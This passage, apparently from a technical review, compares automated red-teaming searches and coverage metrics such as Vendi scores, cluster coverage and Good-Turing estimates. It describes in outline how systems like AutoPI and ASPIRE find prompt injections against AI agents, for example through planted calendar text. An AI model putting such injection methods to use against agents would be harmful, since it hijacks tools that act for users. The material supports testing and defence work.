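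The new method's advantage over GFlowNets was mostly in coverage, as it filled many more cells with tests of roughly the same strength. Dividing each QD-Score by the number of filled cells gives an average harmfulness of about 0.69 for the new method and 0.70 for GFlowNets against the Llama model, 0.62 and 0.67 against Gemma, and 0.86 and 0.82 against Qwen.

Much of the gain came from telling the generator which cell to aim for. Adding this instruction to the initial imitation training raised coverage from 60–73% to 75–83%, before any reinforcement learning. The value of having several generators is less clear. In an easier experiment, a group trained without target cells covered more than a single generator. But against Gemma, going from two generators to four or eight raised coverage only from 96% to 98%.

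### Separate parts for exploring and exploiting

A search must divide its attempts between trying new categories (exploring) and improving what it has found (exploiting). *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), a system that looks for prompt injections that work against AI agents, gives these jobs to separate components. It starts from descriptions of the agent's tools, rather than a fixed grid, and works out where an attacker could plant text and what harm the agent could then cause. It represents these possibilities as a graph, with routes that lead, for example, from a calendar entry through the agent's planning to an email. After each test, it records which links in the route worked and which blocked the attack.

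The explore component proposes tests for consequences and places that earlier tests have neglected. The exploit component completes near misses, repeats successes and tries to extend them to other places or methods. Each component proposes up to eight tests per round for eight rounds. He and colleagues count each new combination of consequence, method and place as a distinct vulnerability if at least one test of it succeeds. They then ran the system with only one of the two components.

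| Version | Success rate | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploring alone found more than three times as many vulnerabilities as exploiting alone, although its success rate was 5.5 percentage points lower. The exploit-only version could work only on candidates from the initial analysis, which partly explains why it found so few. Running both components gave better results on both measures than either did alone, probably because exploration found promising routes and exploitation turned near misses into successes. But if each component kept its usual quota, the full system also ran twice as many tests, which would account for some of the additional vulnerabilities.

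Counting kinds of vulnerability can also change the ranking of defences. A detector called PI-Guard lowered this system's success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while another defence, MELON, barely lowered it, to 51.0%. But *AutoPI* reports that MELON removed more of the distinct vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard.

### A sweep through a taxonomy

AutoPI works through a published taxonomy of prompt injections, which sorts them by how the attacker constructs the text into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The program first tries a fixed starting attack, and then the generator writes one injection for each sub-technique. If none works, it writes three new versions of each failed injection, guided by a judge's explanation of what went wrong. This makes at most $1 + 132 + 3 \times 132 = 529$ attempts per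 scenario. The program moves to the next scenario after the first success.

The researchers compared this sweep with a search that used the same number of attempts to rewrite the fixed starting attack. They ran both against the open model Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 scenarios.

| | Rewriting one strong attack | Sweeping the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with a success | 67.0% | 42.9% |
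| Techniques that worked, after 100 attempts | 20 | 24 |
| Techniques that worked, after 529 attempts | 20 | 31 |

Rewriting broke more scenarios than the sweep, but 99% of its successes kept a technique from the original attack. It found no new techniques after the first 100 attempts, and by then the sweep had already found more techniques. Combining the sweep with a slightly longer run of rewriting raised the share of broken scenarios only from 68.2% to 70.6%, so the sweep mostly found additional ways to break scenarios that were already vulnerable. These additional attacks matter to a developer who plans to train on them, but add little for one who only wants to know which scenarios are vulnerable.

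Rewriting has an advantage only when the starting attack is good. On the IPI Arena benchmark, the same starting attack failed in all 41 scenarios. Rewriting it broke 12 scenarios, while the sweep broke 14 and covered more classes of technique. The difference is too small to show that sweeping is better there, but rewriting clearly no longer had an advantage.

The sweep also used more techniques successfully than three attackers from other research groups, with 31 for AutoPI and 22 for the best of the others. Some of that lead could come from using the same taxonomy to generate the attacks and count the successes, a problem the next section discusses. With 98 successes from each attacker, the gap narrowed to 22.9 techniques versus 20.4. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the sweep broke just six of 97 scenarios, too few to say much about the range of its attacks.

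### Combinatorial testing

Engineers have long used combinatorial testing for software with many settings. It covers every combination of values for a few features at a time. With three features, such as topic, tone and length, and three values for each, there are 27 possible tests. But if any fault depends on at most two features, the tests only need to include every pair of values from different features. There are also 27 such pairs, and each test contains three, so nine well-chosen tests can cover them all.

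The savings grow with the number of features. Eight features with five values each have $5^8 = 390{,}625$ combinations, which would take more than 20 days to run at five seconds per test. Covering every pair of values from different features requires at least 25 tests. Covering every combination of values from any four features, which engineers call 4-wise testing, requires at least 625, but it guarantees only that each of these combinations appears at least once. If a chatbot fails on a combination 10% of the time and that combination is tested only once, the chatbot will probably pass.

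Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues at BMW and the Technical University of Munich compared 4-wise testing with an evolutionary search in *STELLAR* (2026). One system they tested was a BMW car assistant that recommends places to drivers. They described each request by its content (such as cuisine and minimum rating), style (such as politeness or slang) and any errors (such as missing words). A language model turns each combination of these features into a natural request. The search starts with random combinations, keeps those that lead to the worst replies, and creates new ones by swapping or changing features.

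STELLAR found 2.5 times as many failures on average as the methods it was compared with, but the failures it found in safety tests of weaker models were less varied. Sorokin and colleagues measured variety by grouping similar failures into clusters. Against Mistral 7B, random testing reached 92% of the clusters, 4-wise testing 90% and STELLAR 82%. Against GPT-5, which was much harder to break, STELLAR reached 98% and the other two methods reached 96%.

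### Adding diversity to the search

The same group tried to widen the search in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026). The new version keeps an archive of varied failures and rewards a test for being far from its nearest neighbour in the archive, measured by embeddings. It also regularly replaces the least useful tests with new combinations of features. The "greedy" variant draws several random combinations for each replacement and picks the one furthest from the archive.

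The researchers ran more than a million tests on five systems. The table gives results for BMW's navigation assistant and an open-source assistant that controls functions such as windows and lights, averaged over the three language models they tried in each.

| Method | Navigation: failures per run | Navigation: clusters reached | Car control: failures per run | Car control: clusters reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
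| STELLAR | 196 | 94% | 90 | 47% |
| Greedy diversity search | 147 | 99% | 50 | 50% |
| 4-wise testing | 122 | 94% | 57 | 28% |
| Random testing | 125 | 94% | 25 | 54% |

Rewarding diversity reduced the number of failures found by a quarter in navigation and by nearly half in car control, while slightly increasing the number of clusters reached. Across all five systems, the greedy search and random testing each reached 78% of the clusters, compared with 73% for 4-wise testing and 72% for STELLAR.

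These percentages come from equal-sized samples. If one method found 200 failures and another found 50, Sorokin and colleagues counted the clusters in 50 failures from each. This is the right comparison for a developer who has time to read only 50. It doesn't show which method found more kinds of failure in total, and STELLAR's additional failures could well include kinds that random testing missed.

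In car control, the 4-wise method found more than twice as many failures as random testing, but they fell into about half as many clusters. Many different combinations of features must have produced similar failures, as in the leap-year example, so a test set can cover the inputs evenly without covering the failures evenly.

### Branching a conversation

A customer-service agent may fail only after several turns, so each test is a whole conversation with a simulated customer. Developers usually run each task many times from the beginning, which spends much of the budget on the same greetings and identity checks. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) proposes DIVERT, a method that starts some tests partway through the conversation.

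DIVERT saves the complete state of the conversation, including the agent's databases, before every customer message. A language model then picks the message where a different reply would probably change the agent's behaviour most. It writes three alternatives that keep the customer's original purpose, and the program continues from the one least similar to the original. In one airline example, the agent correctly refused to cancel a booking in the original conversation. When the new message gave an insurance confirmation number, the agent cancelled the booking, although its own records showed no insurance.

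Nakash and colleagues compared four versions, each with 12 conversations per task. The results are averages for airline, retail and telecom tasks.

| Version | Tasks with at least one failure | Failures per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full conversations | 78 | 13.6 |
| 8 full conversations and 4 branches | 75 | 15.1 |
| The same, with new customer replies | 80 | 15.8 |
| The same, choosing the least similar reply | 81 | 16.2 |

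Branching alone saved tokens but found failures in fewer tasks, because every branch shared its beginning with an earlier conversation. With the new replies added, the full method found failures in only three more tasks than ordinary testing, but it produced 19% more failures for the same number of tokens.

The simulated customer may have caused some of these failures. A judge model classified about a quarter of the new messages as not fitting the customer's purpose. The share was slightly higher for the original messages, at 28%, so DIVERT did not create this problem, but these mismatches make the absolute number of failures less reliable.

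### Failures that nobody listed

Searching by category can miss a kind of failure that the grid's designer did not think of. If the grid has no feature for conversation length, nothing directs the search toward long conversations. AutoPI has a similar gap between its categories because it uses one sub-technique at a time, while the typical hand-written injection combines three techniques.

The search may find an unlisted kind of failure by accident while filling a listed cell. But a grid that stores one test per cell will discard the test that exposed this failure if the cell's current test works better. Within a cell, the search can therefore become as narrow as a generator trained for success. Storing several tests per cell helps only if they differ from one another.

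One remedy is to change the list. AutoPI can use a new version of its taxonomy without changes to the program, although its developers have tried only one taxonomy so far. ASPIRE goes further: it derives its list from the tested agent's tools and updates its graph of possible routes as results come in. This makes it less dependent on a general list, but it can still miss consequences that its initial analysis overlooks.

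A search can also form categories as it runs. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts with similar text into "species" instead of using a predefined grid. The drawback is that the categories again depend on text similarity. Sorokin and colleagues' archive also needs no list of failure types, though it does need a list of input features. A developer can combine the approaches by searching a grid, reading the failures that fit its categories badly, and adding new categories before the next search.

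### Equal weight for unequal cells

Coverage and the QD-Score give every cell the same weight. In the 154-cell grid, each category of harm accounts for 11 cells. A model that failed only on requests about weapons of mass destruction and one that failed only on defamation would each have failures in 7% of the cells, though few people would consider them equally safe.

This problem is easy to reduce because the search keeps separate results for each cell. A developer can give serious harms more weight in the score or make more attempts at them. Weighting every cell equally is also a choice, and it favors categories with more cells, which often reflects only how finely the author happened to divide them.

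For security, the weakest category may matter more than any average. *AutoPI* cites a Google test in which an attacker free to choose its techniques failed against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 60% of scenarios. An attacker restricted to one particular kind of technique failed in only 36%. Both had up to 150 attempts. The first attacker could have used the same technique but evidently didn't explore it fully. So even a developer who cares only about the worst case has good reason to search categories separately.

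### Attempts spent on empty cells

Some cells stay empty because the target resists that kind of test, and others because the combination makes no sense. In AutoPI's sweep of AgentDojo, 54 of the 132 sub-techniques appeared in no successful injection. In a scenario that the sweep failed to break, 216 of the 529 attempts (41%) used those 54. The program tries the most promising techniques first and stops at the first success, so some of the 54 might have worked if it had continued.

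Rainbow Teaming can make the waste worse because it favors weak cells. Once it has found good tests for the easy cells, it concentrates on the ones that may be impossible to fill. ASPIRE avoids some of this waste by marking routes as blocked or exhausted. STELLAR removes combinations that make no sense, such as a choice of cuisine at a car repair shop.

Failed attempts still have some use, because a developer also wants to know what the target resists. But a few failures are weak evidence of resistance. If each attempt in a cell has a 1% chance of success, 20 attempts will all fail 82% of the time. ASPIRE's reports therefore present failed attempts as a sign of where an attack stalled, not as proof of security. *T-MAP* (2026), another grid-based search for attacks on agents, also separates full successes from partial ones, since a cell that looks filled may contain only an attack that partly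 succeeded.

Each feature a developer adds multiplies the number of cells and leaves fewer attempts for each. With 154 cells, 2,000 attempts allow about 13 per cell. Adding ten languages as a third feature makes 1,540 cells, with 1.3 attempts for each. As in combinatorial testing, a developer can then cover every pair of categories instead of every cell. This takes 154 well-chosen cells, with about 13 attempts for each, but it can miss failures that occur only when a particular topic, style and language are combined.

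## What counts as a distinct failure, and how coverage is scored

Coverage scores, such as 98% of a grid filled or 90% of failure clusters reached, depend on how researchers decide which failures are the same. Researchers have used word overlap, embedding distance, clusters and taxonomies, and these measures can rank the same test sets differently.

A coverage score has to count distinct failures rather than inputs. Sorokin and colleagues point out that if a driver asks for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4, the assistant might suggest a Chinese restaurant, one rated below 4, or one that doesn't exist. This one request can expose three kinds of failure, while the thousand leap-year questions exposed only one. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need the target's replies and, ideally, the cause of each failure.

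### Averages of similarity

Self-BLEU misses paraphrases and is also easy to game. *AutoPI* warns that generators can inflate both word-overlap scores and embedding distance with superficial edits such as changing letter case.

Mean embedding distance also barely changes with the number of kinds of failure once there are more than a few. Suppose a large set of failures contains $m$ equally common kinds, and the distance between two failures is 0 if they are the same kind and 1 if they are not. The mean distance is then the probability that two failures picked at random are of different kinds, which is $1-1/m$. This is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred.

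### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng, in *The Vendi Score* (2022), proposed a measure that behaves more like a count. It starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs of $n$ items, with 1 for each item's similarity to itself. Dividing the table by $n$ and computing its eigenvalues gives $n$ numbers, $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_n$, that are never negative and add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each is the share of the set that lies in one independent direction. The score is

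$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

If the items fall into groups of identical texts, and texts from different groups have no similarity, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the set. Two equal groups score 2, and four equal groups score 4. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains that the score ranges from 1, when all the items are identical, to $n$, when no two are similar.

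Rare kinds of failure add little to the Vendi score. If 91 of 100 failures are of one kind and the other nine are each of a different kind, the set contains ten kinds but scores only 1.6. A set split evenly between two kinds scores 2.0, although a developer looking for faults to repair would learn more from the first set.

The score also tends to rise with the number of items, so it's comparable only between sets of the same size. In *AutoPI*'s experiments, the full taxonomy sweep scored 9.7 on one benchmark, from 98 successful attacks, and 5.4 on another, from eight. Large sets are slow to score, because computing time grows with the cube of the number of items.

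### Three sets of six failures

Suppose three generators each find six failures in a medical chatbot, and the developer has a list of ten failure modes:

- Set A has three copies each of two unrelated questions, which fail for different reasons.
- Set B has six leap-year questions on different subjects. Any two have a similarity of 0.5.
- Set C has six questions about one medicine. Any two have a similarity of 0.6, but each exposes a different fault, such as a wrong dose or an invented side effect.

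In set A, nine of the 15 pairs are unrelated questions, so the mean distance is 9/15, or 0.60. In set B, one eigenvalue is $(1+5\times 0.5)/6 \approx 0.58$ and the other five are $0.5/6 \approx 0.08$, so the Vendi score is 3.9.

| | Mean distance | Vendi score | Failure modes reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.60 | 2.0 | 2 of 10 |
| Set B | 0.50 | 3.9 | 1 of 10 |
| Set C | 0.40 | 3.2 | 6 of 10 |

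Each measure puts a different set first. Set C is the most useful for repairs, yet it has the lowest mean distance.

Measuring the similarity of the replies as well as the questions can help. If the six replies in set C had nothing in common, averaging the two similarities would raise its Vendi score to 5.0. Set B's score would stay at 3.9 if its replies were as alike as its questions.

### The share of clusters reached

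To form their clusters, Sorokin and colleagues pool the failures that all the methods found, compute an embedding of each request together with its reply, and group similar ones, choosing the number of clusters that separates the groups best. If there are $m$ clusters, and a share $p_i$ of a method's failures falls in cluster $i$, they compute

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of clusters with } p_i > 0}{m}, \qquad \text{evenness} = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln m}.$$

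A cluster with one failure counts as much towards coverage as a cluster with fifty. Evenness, or normalised entropy, is 1 if the failures are spread equally over the clusters and 0 if they are all in one.

Cluster coverage and evenness can rank methods differently. In BMW's car-control prototype, with Kimi-K2-Thinking as the language model, 4-wise combinatorial testing reached all the clusters and random testing reached 97% of them. But 4-wise testing had lower evenness, 0.88 against 0.93, so the failures it found were more concentrated in a few clusters.

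A method can reach every cluster and still miss some failure modes, because the clusters contain only failures that the compared methods found. Adding another method can create new clusters, which increases the denominator and lowers the other methods' scores. Because the clusters depend on embeddings, they may still separate failures that have the same cause but different subjects.

### The share of categories with a success

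A taxonomy avoids some of these problems because its categories exist before the test. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define coverage over $k$ categories as

$$C = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{x}\, V_j(x) > \tau_j\Big],$$

where $V_j(x)$ is a detector's score for category $j$ on test $x$ and $\tau_j$ is a threshold. The bracket counts as 1 if at least one test exceeds the threshold and as 0 otherwise. More variants of the same attack don't raise the score. But it's also easy to reach 100% when the categories are broad. Wei and colleagues found 47 vulnerabilities spread over six categories, and six would have been enough for full coverage.

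Because the formula takes the maximum, one false alarm can mark a category as covered. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of good replies, and a developer runs 200 tests in each category against a model that never fails. The chance of at least one false alarm in a category is $1-0.99^{200}$, or about 87%, so the developer would report roughly 87% coverage of failures that don't exist. Someone has to check that the flagged failures used in the score are real.

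It also helps to run each attack more than once. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) ran each of 384 attacks 50 times and found that many rarely worked while others worked much more often. With only one run per attack, an attack that works once in 50 tries can add a category to the score by luck, and an attack that works half the time can be recorded as a failure.

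The coverage score depends on the target as well as the generator. AutoPI's successful attacks covered 31 of 34 techniques against Qwen3.6-35B but only nine against Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku was much harder to attack, and the researchers used fewer scenarios and a stricter labelling rule against it. A low score can result from a narrow generator or a robust target, so it is weak evidence of either unless the developer also reports how many attempts each category received.

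Coverage also does not measure how much a generator relies on one technique. Climbing the Hill, a generator trained with reinforcement learning, succeeded with 21 techniques, but one of them appeared in over 99% of its successful attacks.

### Comparing equal numbers of failures

Sorokin and colleagues compare equal-sized samples because a method that finds more failures has more chances to reach a new cluster. If a method found $n$ failures, of which $n_i$ were of kind $i$, a random sample of $k$ contains on average

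$$\sum_i \left(1-\frac{\binom{n-n_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

different kinds. The fraction is the chance that the sample misses kind $i$ altogether.

Suppose one method finds 200 failures, 180 of one kind and two each of ten others. Another finds 20 failures, two each of ten kinds. The first method has found 11 kinds and the second ten. But a random sample of 20 of the first method's failures contains only 2.9 kinds on average, while the second method's 20 failures contain ten.

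Damianakis and Psounis, who developed AutoPI, wrote the taxonomy that both guides its search and measures its coverage. To limit the resulting bias, they had a language model label every successful attack from its text alone, with no information about its generator or the intended technique. Labelling from the text mattered because only 73% of the sweep's labelled successes contained the sub-technique that the program had requested.

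They also measured diversity with embeddings, which don't depend on the taxonomy. They first replaced each attack's goal and names with placeholders so that differences in subject wouldn't count. The table compares 98 successful attacks from each method. PIMiner uses a library of strategies, and AutoDojo has a language model improve its attacks.

| | Techniques covered | Mean distance | Vendi score |
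|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 22.9 | 0.47 | 9.7 |
| AutoPI, sweep without refinement | 21.3 | 0.43 | 6.7 |
| PIMiner | 20.4 | 0.45 | 9.7 |
| AutoDojo | 18.9 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 16.5 | 0.32 | 5.9 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one attack | 14.9 | 0.41 | 8.0 |

The method of rewriting one attack covered the fewest techniques but had the third-highest Vendi score. AutoDojo's attacks were the most alike by both embedding measures, yet they covered more techniques than the attacks from two other methods.

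The embeddings only partly confirm AutoPI's lead. With a second embedding model, PIMiner came first on both embedding measures. But on the harder scenarios, which the fixed starting attack didn't break, AutoPI's full sweep led on techniques and on both embedding measures with either model. Counting the successes with a taxonomy the researchers didn't write would be a stronger check.

The sample size can also change which method ranks higher. With eight successes each, PIMiner covered 14.3 techniques and AutoPI's full sweep covered 10.1, but AutoPI led from about 60 successes onwards. PIMiner's attacks typically combine several techniques, and coverage counts all of them, even any that didn't help the attack succeed. A curve showing coverage at every sample size is therefore more informative than a single comparison, especially because the method with the fewest successes usually determines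 the sample size.

### Broad and narrow categories

The level of detail affects both the score and the differences between methods. This table uses all the successes against Qwen3.6-35B.

| | 6 classes | 34 techniques | 132 sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 100% | 91% | 59% |
| PIMiner | 100% | 65% | 36% |
| Climbing the Hill | 100% | 62% | 29% |

The three methods look equally thorough at the broadest level, but at the narrowest level AutoPI misses two fifths of the list and Climbing the Hill misses more than two thirds.

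Similarity thresholds have the same effect. In the first version of their search, Sorokin and colleagues removed a request as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to another was above 0.8. All six questions about the medicine in set C are distinct by that rule, but they would all be duplicates of one another with a threshold of 0.55.

The choice of what to count can determine whether a defence appears to work. Three defences removed between 7% and 19% of distinct vulnerabilities by ASPIRE's count, but *AutoPI* reports that none of them reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

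Narrow categories are harder to apply consistently. AutoPI's labels came from three separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 on each text. On average, two runs shared 96% of their labels for classes, 90% for techniques and 84% for sub-techniques. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoDojo had four successes, all with the same text. The three runs agreed on the technique but not on the sub-technique, so AutoDojo scored one technique and no sub-techniques. Agreement between runs of one model doesn't show that people would agree, since the runs may make the same mistakes.

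### What an omitted category hides

For security, an omitted category can only make the target look better. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which the target withstands the best attacker who uses only techniques from class $c$. An attacker is free to choose the weakest class, so the target's robustness is the lowest $R_c$ over the set $\mathcal{C}$ of all classes. If a developer tests only some of them, $S$, then

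$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} R_c.$$

Suppose the target withstands 90% of attacks in one class, 80% in another and 40% in a third. A developer who leaves out the third class reports a worst case of 80%, twice the true value. Leaving out the first class instead would keep the worst case at 40%. Omitting a class can never make the reported worst case lower than the true one.

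The argument doesn't apply to averages. The average over all three classes is 70%, and leaving out the strongest class lowers it to 60%. The argument also assumes that the developer knows the true $R_c$ for each class tested. If the attacks within a class are weak, the class looks safer than it is, as in Google's test of Gemini 3.8 Flash, where a general attacker failed more often than one restricted to a single kind of technique.

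Too few tests can cause the opposite error. If ten classes all have a true robustness of 90% and the developer runs 20 tests in each, the lowest observed score will average about 79%, because at least one class will usually score low by chance. A developer should retest the weakest class with new cases before reporting its score.

### Coverage in software testing

Software engineers, who have worked on this problem for longer, usually define coverage as the share of a program's code that the tests run. A test can't find a bug in code it never runs, but it can run a faulty line without producing a wrong result.

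Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested how well code coverage predicts the number of faults a set of tests finds. They drew 31,000 random sets from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs. They then planted faults by making small changes to the code, such as reversing a condition, and measured how many each set detected.

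Sets of tests with higher coverage found more faults, with rank correlations of about 0.8 to 0.95, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. But larger sets run more code and find more faults. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets with the same number of tests, the correlation fell to almost zero for one program and to between 0.46 and 0.85 for another. They concluded that low coverage can reveal untested parts of a program, but high coverage doesn't show that the tests are good.

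Holmes later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that such comparisons reveal little about real testing because developers don't choose a fixed number of tests at random.

They also show how fixing the size can hide a strong relationship when a study looks at one fault at a time. In one example, 23 of 6,068 available tests detected a real fault, so a random tenth of the tests would include at least one of the 23 about 91% of the time. Since nearly every set finds the fault, coverage has little variation to explain, and the correlation couldn't exceed about 0.56 even if the relationship were perfect. This objection applies less to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of many faults that each set found.

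Chen and colleagues instead added tests one at a time, choosing each because it ran new code, and compared the resulting sets with random sets of the same size. Across 231 real faults, the sets chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the fault. But when the researchers kept only enough tests to preserve full coverage, the smaller sets often missed faults that the original sets had found. So coverage is useful for choosing the next test, but reaching full coverage is a poor reason to stop adding tests.

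### Neuron coverage

Code coverage is of little use for neural networks, because almost any input runs the same code. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares it to the share of a program's statements that the tests run.

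Neuron coverage depends heavily on the network and on how strongly a neuron must respond to count as active. *DeepXplore* reports that 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 58% of the neurons in one network and 84% in another. But *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons. It also reports that further tests could still find unusual behaviour after coverage had reached 100%, so full coverage doesn't show that testing is complete.

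Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues asked in a 2020 paper whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) returned to the question, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews a proposed replacement for neuron coverage.

For language models, the closest equivalent to code coverage is often the share of input combinations that the tests try. ASTRAL, an earlier testing tool, works through a table of these combinations. In safety tests by Sorokin and colleagues, ASTRAL reached 48% of the failure clusters on average, while random testing reached 65%. Random testing drew on a larger set of input features, which may explain part of the gap. Still, working through the table did not ensure a wide range of failures.

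### Checking a coverage claim

A coverage figure needs a published list of categories, preferably one that the developer fixed before testing. Otherwise the developer can merge or drop categories that the tests missed. The list also needs a version number. If researchers added six techniques to the 34 in AutoPI's taxonomy, the same 31 successes would give 78% coverage instead of 91%.

The developer can also plant known faults and see how many the tests find. For a shopping assistant, the developer might change some prices in the database, remove a rule from the instructions, or train the model to make a particular arithmetic mistake. The test writers shouldn't know what the faults are. If the tests find 14 of 20, estimated coverage is 70%, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%.

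Planted faults are informative only if they resemble real ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes cite evidence that faults planted by hand are harder to detect than real faults. Chen and colleagues suggest checking the connection directly by measuring what share of the tests that detect a planted fault also detect a known real one. If eight of the ten tests that detect the planted fault also detect the real one, the share is 0.8. If the share is near zero for every known real fault, detecting the planted fault is weak evidence that the tests would find real problems.

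To check whether the categories make sense, the developer can show people pairs of failures and ask whether each pair has the same fault. Simple percentages of agreement can mislead here, because most pairs are different. If two people each answer "different" for 90% of pairs, they will agree on 82% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two people agree on 90% of the pairs, $\kappa$ is only $(0.90-0.82)/0.18$, or about 0.44.

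People may disagree about how good a single reply is. Sorokin and colleagues had ten people at BMW rate the navigation assistant's replies. A related measure of agreement was 0.62 for whether the reply addressed the request but only 0.43 for whether it was direct enough. If people can't agree on whether a wordy reply is a failure, a precise count of the kinds of wordiness means little.

For a developer who plans to repair the model, the most useful test of a group of failures is whether one repair fixes them all. The developer can design the repair using half of the group, then try it on the other half. If a correction based on leap-year questions about mortgages also fixes those about pregnancies, it makes sense to count both as one failure mode. Otherwise, there are probably at least two faults, however similar the questions look.

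This test needs a control, because a model that refuses every question about dates will also stop miscounting them. The developer should check that the repaired model still answers ordinary questions and look for new failures in other groups. *AutoPI* reports that after researchers trained a model on attacks that clustered around two templates, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

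## Estimating the failures that testing has not found

Taxonomies and planted faults show how many known kinds of failure the tests reached. The results of a finished test campaign also give some evidence about kinds that nobody has listed. Further testing will probably find more new kinds if many kinds have turned up only once, but few if nearly every failure repeats a kind already seen many times. Statisticians use this idea to estimate both the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind and the number of kinds not yet found.

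### The chance that the next failure is new

Alan Turing devised the first estimate while breaking the Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a simple justification, but Good later forgot the details. One simple justification starts with a developer who collects $n+1$ failures, drawn independently from the same source, and sets one aside at random. Its kind is missing from the other $n$ only if that kind occurs exactly once in the collection. So the chance that its kind is new is the number of kinds that occur once, divided by $n+1$.

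The algebra agrees. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a failure is of kind $i$. All $n$ failures miss that kind with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the average unseen mass, the probability that the next failure is of a kind not yet observed, is

$$E[U_n] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

Kind $i$ occurs exactly once in $n+1$ failures with probability $(n+1)\,p_i(1-p_i)^n$. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by $n+1$ gives the same sum. *Forking* (2026) also uses this identity, which holds regardless of how many kinds exist or how common they are.

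A developer who has found $n$ failures, with $s$ kinds seen exactly once, estimates the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind as $s/n$, the Good-Turing estimate. The average of $s/n$ equals the average probability after $n-1$ failures, not $n$, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a proof that the average excess is at most $1/n$.

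Suppose a campaign has found 200 failures in 30 modes, and 8 of those modes appeared once and 4 appeared twice. The estimated probability that the next failure belongs to a new mode (the unseen mass) is 8/200, or 4%, so the developer can expect to read about 25 more failures to find a new mode. If the campaign took 4,000 tests, the estimated chance that the next test exposes a new mode is 8/4,000, or 0.2%.

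With so few failures, the 4% estimate is rough. Chang and colleagues give an approximate standard error of $\sqrt{s+2d}\,/n$, where $d$ is the number of kinds seen twice. Here that is 2 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 7.9%. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives one that allows an error of 36 percentage points with 200 failures, and reducing that to 4 points would take about 16,000 failures.

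Developers usually need more than one example of a failure mode to repair it. Turing's method also estimates the total probability of the modes seen exactly once, as $2d/n$, which is another 4% here. So about 8% of future failures would belong to modes for which the developer has one example or none. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations for which a deployed system has less than some required amount of supporting data.

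### How many kinds are missing

The second estimate, Chao1, comes from ecology. If the tests have found $S$ kinds, it puts the total at

$$\hat S = S + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{s^2}{2d}.$$

In the example, this is $30 + 0.995 \times 64/8$, or about 38, so about eight modes are missing.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that all the rare kinds are equally common and that each turns up $\lambda$ times on average in a campaign of this size. The numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice are then roughly in the proportions $1 : \lambda : \lambda^2/2$. Squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice therefore gives roughly the number never seen. If some kinds are rarer than others, the formula underestimates that number on average, so Chao1 is a lower bound.

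The true number could be far higher. Suppose the target had 100 more modes, each responsible for one failure in 100,000. Together they would make up only 0.1% of failures, and there would be an 82% chance that none appeared among the 200. The unseen mass would hardly change, but the number of missing modes would be 108 instead of eight. A developer can therefore trust the estimate of mass more than the estimate of the count.

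Both estimates depend on a handful of rare modes, so they are sensitive to mistakes about them. If only two modes had appeared twice, Chao1 would give 16 missing modes. If three of the eight modes seen once were false alarms by the judge, the corrected estimates would be 2.5% and three missing modes. Splitting or merging modes also changes the counts. Before relying on either estimate, a developer should have someone read every failure whose mode appeared only once or twice, which is 16 failures in this example.

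### From fuzzers to users

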